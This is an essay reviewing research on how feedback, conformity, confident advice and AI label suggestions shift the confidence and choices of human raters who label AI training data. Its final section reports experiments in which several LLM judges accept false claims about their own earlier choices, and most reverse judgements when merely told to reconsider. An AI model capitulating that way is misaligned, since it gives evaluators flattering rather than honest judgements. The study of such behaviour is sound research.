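Wells and colleagues think the effect occurs because most witnesses don't note how sure they are when they choose. If someone asks later, they have to work it out from whatever they know by then. A witness might reason that they must have had a good view of the culprit, since their choice turned out to be right. In a 1999 experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked some witnesses to spend three minutes thinking privately about their confidence and their view of the culprit before they received any feedback. This largely removed the effect, presumably because the witnesses then had an earlier judgment to remember.

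The researchers had expected that waiting two days before giving feedback would work the same way, because witnesses would have time to form their own opinion. It didn't, as the first table of witnesses' confidence shows. Time alone may not be enough if nothing prompts people to consider how sure they are.

A confidence report taken after feedback, unlike one taken before, mixes the person's original confidence with what they have since heard. Asking people whether the feedback influenced them doesn't separate the two. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of the students who received confirming feedback denied that it had affected their answer about confidence. Yet those who denied it recalled an average confidence of 67%, compared with 41% among students who denied being influenced by disconfirming feedback. Consistency over time doesn't rule out influence either, because students who answered the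 questions immediately gave very similar answers two days later, including those whose first answers came after feedback.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (Wright and Skagerberg, 2007), 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect. Their earlier answers helped to distinguish those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked someone else in the lineup, but learning the result changed the answers they gave.

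Steblay and colleagues therefore recommend recording witnesses' judgements before any feedback, preferably on video. This preserves the original judgements, but people may not make good use of them. When Smalarz showed evaluators videos of what witnesses had said before feedback, the evaluators' judgements did not appear to improve. This was a limited test, because feedback in this experiment had not made it harder for evaluators to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, so the videos had less to correct.

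### When feedback makes no difference

Feedback about performance doesn't always affect confidence. Rechdan and colleagues showed participants a video of a burglary, then showed them a false accuracy score for another witness, either 93% or 28%. In a second experiment, 90 people answered practice questions about a video, and some of them then received good or bad feedback that compared their performance with other people's. The feedback didn't significantly change participants' confidence in their answers to later questions in either experiment.

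This feedback was about a person's general performance, or someone else's, and came before the answers whose confidence the researchers measured, whereas the lineup feedback was about one choice the witness had just made. In the first experiment, 15 of the 54 people who should have seen the other witness's score said they hadn't noticed it. The groups were also small, with about 30 people in each. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.7 standard deviations, so it would probably have found one as large as the lineup effect but could easily have missed a moderate one. Rechdan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which favourable comparison with another witness did raise confidence.

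### Advice that raises confidence more than accuracy

When advice agrees with a person's answer, the person normally keeps the answer, so the advice can change only their confidence. Some increase may be justified. Suppose a rater is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, a colleague is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. With a for the rater's accuracy and b for the colleague's, the chance that the rater is right is:

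if they agree: ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.42 ÷ 0.54 = 78%

if they disagree: a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = 0.28 ÷ 0.46 = 61%

The rater should keep the original answer in both cases, so accuracy stays at 70%. Average confidence should also stay at 70%, because the increases on the 54% of questions where the two agree balance the decreases on the rest. But a rater who becomes more confident after agreement and ignores disagreement will be 74% confident on average and still right only 70% of the time. The students in the 2003 lineup experiment showed this pattern, as their confidence rose a lot after positive feedback but did not clearly fall after negative feedback.

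The calculation also assumes that the colleague's errors are independent of the person's own. But people can come to trust an adviser who often makes the same mistakes they do, as in Pescetelli and Yeung's dot experiment. An AI's advice can also make people more confident without improving their judgment, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

### A rater alone at a screen

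A rater who works alone faces only some of these conditions. No one is present to react with surprise, and in an ordinary comparison the rater chooses before seeing anyone else's choice, so the situation in Asch's experiments doesn't arise unless the screen shows a suggested label.

Raters who work alone can still be identified, though. Some of OpenAI's contractors review the work of others, and a company that checks agreement can see who differs from the majority. A rater who expects to be judged on agreement has a reason to choose what colleagues will probably choose, even without seeing their answers. Deutsch and Gerard's students with the group prize also couldn't see one another, and they conformed the most.

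Rating an AI answer can also be much harder than comparing lines. A rater who doesn't know the history of the Nobel Prize is more like the guessing witnesses, whose confidence moved the most, than the students who could see the right line. Paying such a rater for accuracy might encourage checking, but if checking is impractical, it could also encourage copying, as it seems to have done on Baron and colleagues' hard task.

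Whether feedback distorts a rater's stated confidence depends on when the company asks how confident the rater is. If the question appears with the comparison, before any score or comment, the answer can't reflect feedback on that choice, although comments on earlier tasks might still affect it. If the company asks at the end of a shift, after showing the rater how often reviewers agreed, the answer will be closer to the witnesses' recalled confidence.

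Raters can also see apparent agreement between the answers themselves. If both answers on the screen name Deledda, they may look like two sources that support each other, but answers from the same model may well repeat the same mistake.

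## When groups and forecasters grow surer without growing more accurate

Raters who see one another's answers tend to give more similar answers and feel surer of them. If a company combines their answers, the combined answer doesn't necessarily become more accurate.

Suppose three people guess the year in which Selma Lagerlöf won the Nobel Prize, which was 1909. They guess 1907, 1913 and 1919. The average guess, 1913, is 4 years out, so the crowd's squared error is 16. The individual squared errors are 4, 16 and 100, an average of 40. The difference of 24 is the spread of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from 1913. The same relationship holds for any set of estimates:

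(crowd average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − crowd average)²

Each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's estimate and the crowd average. These differences add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when we square the errors and average them.

Now suppose the three people learn the average, and the two on the outside move halfway towards it.

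| | Guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1907, 1913, 1919 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| After | 1910, 1913, 1916 | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The individual guesses have improved on average, but the crowd's has not. The first range of guesses also included 1909, and the second doesn't.

### Sharing numbers and sharing reasons

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found much the same thing with 144 students at ETH Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and estimated figures such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated the answer to each of six questions five times and earned money for each estimate that came close. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another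 two, and nothing for the remaining two.

When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became much less spread out, but the crowd's error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Yet the students' confidence rose more on these questions than on those they answered without information about other people's estimates. The payments gave them no incentive to conform.

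Lorenz and colleagues describe this as a gain in confidence without a gain in accuracy, which is true of the crowd but less clearly true of its members. If the spread falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too, so students had some reason to feel surer of their own final estimates. The six-point confidence scale can't show whether they became too sure. But the narrow range was not a sign that the group had found the answer.

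Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) were surprised by this result, and in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* they let people talk as well. About 280 undergraduates answered 16 questions twice. Some worked alone both times, and their second estimates were no better than their first. Others made a first estimate alone, chatted online with their group for 90 seconds, and then made a second estimate privately. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. When they estimated the height of the world's tallest building, then 2,723 feet, the median error in one set of groups fell from 2,093 feet to 948.

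Gürçay and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear one another's reasons, which Lorenz's students never did. But the papers also measured different errors. The result for 12 of 16 questions is about individual errors, which usually fall when people converge on a reasonable middle estimate, whereas Lorenz and colleagues tested the error of the crowd. The three people guessing Lagerlöf's year would count as a success if judged by their individual errors, but as a failure if judged as a crowd.

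### Where the crowd starts

The first estimates also matter. Guesses about quantities often include a few that are far too high. In the Zurich experiment, the ordinary average for murders was 838, while the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the estimates, which limits the pull of extreme guesses and gave a crowd estimate of 174. But the students saw the ordinary average, which pulled their estimates upwards. This moved the crowd estimate a little closer to the truth because it had started slightly too low.

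*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) presents a mathematical model of social influence in which people drift towards the average opinion but also hold on to their first one. In the model, the same amount of influence improved the crowd's estimate from some starting points and worsened it from others. For example, a crowd that started too high moved further from the truth.

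In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first estimates included a long tail of very high guesses, crowds tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. When the estimates were more evenly distributed, equal influence worked better. A few very high guesses can badly distort a plain average, and a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made one of them.

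This may be partly because extreme guesses distort a plain average. Taking the median of the first estimates might bring some of the same benefit without discussion. A rater choosing between two answers can't make a wildly high guess, so groups of raters have less to gain this way.

### Who moves whom

People differ in how readily they change their answers to match someone else's. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered 15 factual questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Each person then saw another participant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% and adopted the other answer 4%.

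Most people kept their answer when they were more confident than the other person. They made the largest changes when the other person was more confident and the two answers were moderately far apart. When the answers were close, people usually kept their own but often became more confident.

Following the surer person helps only if that person is more likely to be right. In a separate experiment with 52 people who saw no one else's answers, confidence had almost no correlation with the size of the error (−0.03). At the highest confidence rating, 6, 80% of answers were good or very good. But at 5, 39% were bad or very bad, and at 4, bad answers outnumbered good ones. High confidence became an even poorer guide to accuracy after people had seen others' answers.

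Moussaïd and colleagues then used these patterns in a computer simulation of a group whose members met in pairs many times. Opinions gathered either around a very confident individual or around a large number of unsure people who happened to agree. About 15% of the group had to be confident experts to counteract a large uninformed majority. That figure depends on people behaving the same way over hundreds of meetings, which the experiment didn't test.

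Face-to-face discussion can have similar effects on confidence. Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, asked 650 students to estimate the prices of paintings and discuss some of them on video calls in groups of five. Discussion brought their estimates together and made them more confident, and groups that disagreed more at first converged more. This could be sensible, they note, because people who disagree are more likely to have separate sources of information. They did not examine whether the estimates became more accurate.

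### Teams that forecast well

Forecasting is a good test of group judgement because nobody knows the answer at the time but everyone can check it later. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

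University groups competed to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The Good Judgment Project won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, attributes the project's accuracy to training, teamwork and tracking.

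The training encouraged people to consider how often similar events had happened before and to average multiple estimates. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons. According to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, teams did about 10% better than people working alone. Tracking put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. Top performers usually slip back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that these "superforecasters" did not.

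Members of these teams could share new facts and, once events had happened, find out whose judgement had been good. Lorenz's groups could do neither, and neither can a rater who sees only that four colleagues preferred the Deledda answer.

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer proposed in 1963, tries to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Each member first makes an estimate privately, so nobody starts by copying someone else's error. A moderator then circulates the estimates and the reasons for them without names, and members can revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity keeps members from deferring to a senior colleague or worrying about being seen to change their minds, a concern that seemed to affect some of Deutsch and Gerard's students.

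Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups usually did better than both separate individuals and ordinary discussion groups. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a Delphi group given reasons along with numbers was more accurate than one given only numbers. Later Delphi rounds can still make people converge on a wrong answer, but a record of the first estimates shows how much of the final agreement was there at the start.

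### Markets for advice

Forecasters in a tournament do best by being accurate, but those who sell advice also have to attract customers. Radzevick and Moore (2011) found in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* that overconfidence helped advisers do this. The advisers were overconfident even without competitors, and competition made them more so.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a reposted press account, describes a game of this kind from Moore's research. Advisers estimated people's weights, and buyers chose whose advice to buy after seeing how confident each adviser was, but not the estimates. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and the advisers responded by giving more and more precise answers. This escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice.

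Later in the game, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect. That fits poorly with the calibration hypothesis, which predicts that confident advisers lose credibility once people see their errors. This may be because buyers had to choose someone, and confidence is easier to compare than a record of errors.

In a preference comparison, a rater is in a similar position to a buyer with several advisers, except that the rater can read both answers before choosing. A rater who scores one answer at a time does not have a more confident answer to compare it with.

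### Forecasters advised by AI

The advice in more recent experiments comes from AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers estimated how much weight the advice received:

final forecast = (1 − weight) × first forecast + weight × advice

People gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from a personal AI or a human expert, though the margins of error overlapped. With a weight of 0.65, someone who first says 40 and then sees advice of 60 ends up at 53. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than first ones, so people were right to give the advice some weight.

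People find it harder to judge how much weight an unfamiliar adviser deserves. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) varied the quality of an AI that helped people detect lies. When participants had to judge the AI's accuracy for themselves, they overestimated the weak and medium versions but judged the strong one about right. They were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they expected it to be accurate, so the weaker versions probably had more influence than their accuracy warranted.

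In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave some forecasters a deliberately bad AI adviser. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often things usually happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 Turbo versions directly about the migrants, the first version's forecast was 20% too high and the second's was 471% too high.

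The error was 24% lower than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. Without one confusing question about Bitcoin, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The researchers decided to drop that question only after seeing the results, so the ranking of the two assistants remains uncertain.

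Without the Bitcoin question, the bad assistant seems to have helped individuals but made the crowd worse, perhaps by pulling many people in the same wrong direction. The average individual error was 0.47 with the bad assistant and 0.67 in the control group. But when the researchers took the median forecast for each question, the error was 0.28 with the bad assistant and 0.15 in the control group. With the Bitcoin question included, the crowd also did better with the bad assistant.

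Schoenegger and colleagues didn't record forecasts before people consulted the AI, so we can't tell how much anyone's forecast changed. AI advisers have also improved since 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as superforecasters. Most people would therefore be right to give such an adviser a lot of weight, though they could still become too sure of the resulting forecast.

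### Catching an AI's confidence

An AI can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues had 270 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of about 80%, so its confidence matched its accuracy.

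Participants were right only 64% of the time without help. During the middle stage, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's and stayed closer afterwards, but their accuracy didn't change. At that stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Telling people after each question whether they had been right reduced the effect. Everyone worked with the AI, so some of the change may have come from practice alone.

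*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) varied an AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and later took a test without it. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate AI. Another saw adjusted probabilities that matched its accuracy and were often close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its verdicts.

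All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, mainly by giving fewer extreme answers. Combining the paper's estimates gives this group a Brier score of about 0.26 before it saw the AI and 0.22 afterwards. Before seeing the AI, these participants put about 70% of the cells in the right category, but they were so sure when they were wrong that they scored slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time.

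*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who received a recommendation from an AI tended to stay near their first belief, and that their response depended on how confident they were and whether the advice confirmed that belief.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot in which people who used AI to check a guess they had already made did especially poorly. Their average Brier score was 0.32, compared with 0.15 for people without AI. But there were only nine of them, and Ming identified them afterwards from how they had worked, so they may have been worse forecasters to begin with.

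### A test for changes of mind

A company can use the same scoring to test whether raters should change their minds when they see a cue such as a colleague's label or an AI's verdict. It can choose questions with known answers and ask raters for the probability that an answer is correct, before and after they see the cue. If their scores improve on average, the raters are generally right to revise. A single revision isn't enough to tell, since a sensible change of mind can still worsen a rater's score.

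Suppose a rater says which of two answers is correct, is right a share r of the time, and always states the same confidence c. The average Brier score is then:

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = r(1 − r) + (c − r)²

The last term penalizes any gap between confidence and accuracy, so honest, well-calibrated raters get the best score they can for what they know. Here are invented results for raters who see their colleagues' labels.

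| | Share right | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the labels | 60% | 70% | 0.250 |
| After, with no change in confidence | 62% | 70% | 0.242 |
| After, with higher confidence | 62% | 85% | 0.289 |

The labels contained some useful information, because raters got two more answers right in every hundred. But if the raters also became 15 points surer, their scores would get worse. At 62% accuracy, they could raise their confidence to at most 74% before it cancelled out the benefit of the extra correct answers.

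Some raters would improve just by thinking again, so a comparison group should give a second answer without seeing any cue. The company should also score the combined answer. Suppose an answer is correct, and three raters put the probability of that at 30%, 60% and 90%, then move to 45%, 60% and 75% after seeing one another's numbers. Their individual squared errors fall from an average of 0.22 to 0.175, but their average probability is still 60%, with a squared error of 0.16, so the company gains nothing if it uses only the average.

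A better score also doesn't prove the cue contained evidence about which answers were right. Overconfident raters can improve their scores just by becoming less sure of everything, much as the novices did after seeing the cautious AI. So the company should check whether raters also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The test questions need to resemble the real work, because colleagues who are reliable on easy facts may all make the same mistake on harder ones. The test also can't cover matters of taste, such as warmth or style.

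## How the labelling job itself can shift raters' answers

Some labelling tools suggest a label for the rater to approve. Others show the answer the rater has just chosen and ask for a reason. The instructions may also describe the system that wrote the answers. The company running the project controls all of these, and any of them can change which label the rater chooses.

### Suggested labels

To save time, a company can have a language model label the data and then ask people to check its work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this arrangement with 410 online workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. Most of the material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19. Five people labelled each excerpt, deciding which of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to it. Some worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's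 labels listed below the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from an AI, or found them already highlighted on the form.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save workers time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of that extra time went to a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Everyone who had suggestions for the New York excerpts reported more confidence in their answers than the workers without them. The paper contradicts itself on whether confidence also rose in a smaller repeat with conversations from Boston.

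The labels also moved a long way towards GPT-4's. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers applied too.

| Workers who had to agree on a label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4's labels were identical in both tests, but it scored 0.47 against unassisted workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions would also have changed an analyst's conclusions about the conversations. By majority vote, unassisted workers found 4 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data,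 while assisted workers found 19.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, and the workers may have accepted apt labels they would otherwise have missed. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. But GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted workers (0.47 and 0.44). The two models may apply the labels in a similar way that differs from how most people apply them, though ordinary noise in the workers' labels could produce the same gap.

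### When the suggestions can be checked

Raters were right to follow label suggestions in an experiment by Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), reported in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, sorted tweets by their attitude to government measures. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time. Students who saw suggestions from a model trained on the experts' labels were right 91% of the time, and they agreed with one another more.

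Those suggestions were unusually good, matching the experts on 97% of the 60 tweets. The tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, which was right only 68% of the time on tweets held back from its training. Still, the students accepted only about 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so Tilman Beck and colleagues saw no sign that the students were deferring more over time.

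A different Beck ran a much larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. A typical screen stated that a company's emissions for a given year were 533, "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and they scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion.

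People caught 82% of the wrong suggestions that contained a typing error and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error meant applying the definitions in the instructions, even though these appeared on every screen. Human checks on a model's labels are therefore weakest when checking them requires understanding, which is probably also when the model is most likely to make mistakes.

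Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions as a result, including fewer of the correct ones. The extra work raised their threshold for objecting but didn't make them less accurate. They handled 68% of the tables correctly, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who took part. A rating form that requires a written reason only from raters who disagree with a suggested label could have the same effect, leaving more of the model's errors uncorrected.

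About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, while the sceptics rejected more correct ones. The sceptics' advantage depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, and with a better model the same sceptics could have been the less accurate group.

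Participants treated later suggestions much the same whether their first three had all been wrong or all been right. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy. Jacob Beck and colleagues suspect that people were already trying hard, or that the bonus was too small and the chance of winning it too low. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how well people would have done without them.

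A suggestion can make each rater more accurate and still make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose five raters answer questions that have two possible answers. Each rater is right 70% of the time, a model is right 75% of the time, and all of their errors are independent. Now suppose each rater accepts the model's suggestion without thought half the time and otherwise decides alone.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
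|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 70% | 72.5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority of five | 84% | 79% |

When the model's suggestion is wrong, it leads several raters toward the same wrong answer, so their vote no longer corrects the error. A company that measured individual accuracy and agreement would see both improve and think the suggestions had helped.

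### Defending an answer one rejected

In some rating tasks, raters see the answer they chose and are asked to justify their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu used that step to test for choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from the hh-rlhf dataset. After some of the choices, they saw a single answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked for a reason. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

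Participants accepted 91% of the 200 swaps without objecting, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Some gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected. One participant, comparing two answers about why Lucifer is called the "morning star", chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

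Wu counted a swap as noticed only when the participant wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked. Criticising the answer didn't count. Yet 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have suspected a fault in the page and said nothing. People went along with 91% of the swaps, but the share they failed to notice is probably lower.

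In ordinary labelling, the company records the rater's click and nobody swaps it. Participants in the study clicked before they saw the misleading page, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, or that raters choose at random. The page also hid the other answer, so participants had to rely on their memory of two short texts they may have cared very little about. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above chance, which suggests that many of the pairs were close calls.

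The experiment is evidence against some common ways of checking labels. A sensible written reason is weak evidence that the rater chose for that reason, because participants could give one for an answer they had rejected. Asking raters to confirm their past labels would probably miss most mistakes, including any introduced by faulty software. The false message changed what participants later reported about their decision, as praise does with eyewitnesses. But Wu did not ask how confident participants were, so we don't know whether the message also made them more confident.

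False feedback might affect later labels too. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped photograph of a face carried the false preference into later choices. The RLHF experiment can't show whether this happens with AI answers, because nobody in it judged the same pair again.

### The same rater, the same answer, a different score

Raters have to give an answer whether or not they have a preference. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that adding an "I don't know" option changes the results a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored AI replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers searched for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical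 items.

When one person rated the same or a similar item twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person saw an AI answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

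Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given clearly different scores to exactly the same reply. In 25 of them, they concluded that the rater had no real preference, usually because the reply was too trivial to prompt one. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, when an AI declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model, a rater could call the reply balanced one time and evasive another. These are the researchers' interpretations, since no one can directly observe that a preference is missing. Carelessness is the obvious alternative explanation, but the researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of them.

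In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, which is why removing the least consistent raters moved the verdicts towards "harmful". This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. The link between consistency and higher scores may be partly arithmetic, because someone who scores almost everything above 90 will rarely give two scores 15 points apart. The analysis also relied on only seven pairs of similar requests, and the researchers had to judge for themselves which pairs meant the same thing.

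These studies of inconsistency didn't vary an answer's tone, but they suggest that tone could have the most influence when a rater has no settled view. That rater still has to choose, and a firm sentence or a highlighted label offers an easy way to decide.

### Beliefs about what a system can do

Raters may also judge the same behaviour differently depending on how capable they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with clips from a driving simulator. Each of 15 pairs had a quick drive that would be dangerous if the car copied it badly, and a slower drive that left more room for error. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Each group had 46 people after attention checks and some balancing of numbers.

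People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from people who had watched nothing. The analysis also used only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident.

This shift isn't necessarily a mistake, but it can spoil the labels if the rater's belief about the system is false. Someone helping to train a clumsy car has good reason to discourage it from driving close to the edge. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs and found that it scored better when the simulated rater had an accurate belief about its control. When the agent made a random move half of the time, it scored −7.4 if the rater knew about its clumsiness and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control. When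 the agent did have perfect control, it scored 7.9 if the rater assumed so and 3.5 if the rater didn't.

One short video gives people little basis for any belief about a car, and the crash may simply have made them think about accidents. The experiment also didn't involve text, so it can't show whether raters check a confidently worded claim less carefully when they hear that it came from a company's best model.

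### Emotional strain, an untested hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distress could also shift labels. Some raters spend their days reading about abuse, self-harm and violence. Under this hypothesis, sustained strain may lead them to favour replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over replies that move on to practical help.

The proposal comes with a simple calculation:

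overall shift in preference = share of labels made under strain × shift that strain causes

If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, the whole dataset shifts by 3 points. A second formula covers the information lost when raters share working conditions:

effective number of raters = number of raters ÷ [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups]

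With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The average shift would still be 3 points, but it would be much harder to measure. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

No experiment has yet shown that strain changes preference labels. Most of the evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderators, whose job only partly overlaps with preference rating. The most direct test would check whether raters favour validating replies more as they read more distressing material, but that needs records that only the companies have. If labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Outsiders can check whether finished models are especially validating with distressed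 users, but a company might have wanted them to be. The hypothesis also concerns warmth, so even if it is right, we still wouldn't know whether tired or upset raters are easier to sway with a confident tone.

### Scores, reviewers and agreement targets

A target for agreement can lead a rater to choose an answer they think is wrong. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that Lagerlöf was the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature, but expects 70% of colleagues to pick the more firmly worded answer, which names Deledda. The rater should choose Lagerlöf if the company rewards accuracy, but Deledda if it rewards agreement. A rater who knows a reviewer's tastes has a similar incentive to choose the answer the reviewer would like.

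Grading raters on agreement would be a worse problem than ordinary susceptibility to tone, because even raters who recognise that a confident answer is wrong would have a reason to choose it if they expected their colleagues to. Deutsch and Gerard's group prize increased conformity, but their students saw what they took to be one another's answers. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* depended on matching experts' answers and had no effect. Neither experiment paid people to predict what unseen colleagues would say, so neither measures the size of this effect in labelling work. A company could measure it by randomly assigning raters to be graded on accuracy, on agreement or not at all, and comparing how often each group chose firm but wrong answers.

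### LLM judges under pressure

An LLM judge can change its answer when someone disagrees with it, even though it has no hourly pay to protect or colleagues to please. Wu had fifteen language models choose between the answers in 200 pairs from hh-rlhf and explain their choices, then continued each conversation in one of several ways.

In one version, the next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model, as the misleading page had done to human participants. Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models did far better than the human participants, but the comparison isn't fair because the models could still consult their original choices and reasons in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only their choice at the start, without reasons, four of them became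 much easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false statements.

In another version, the message described the model's choice correctly but added, without giving an argument, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model changed 91.4% of its judgements. That figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error mixed up the two kinds of message for the other two. Many of the models that changed their judgements had just shown that they could keep track of their own choice, so forgetting it can't explain the change.

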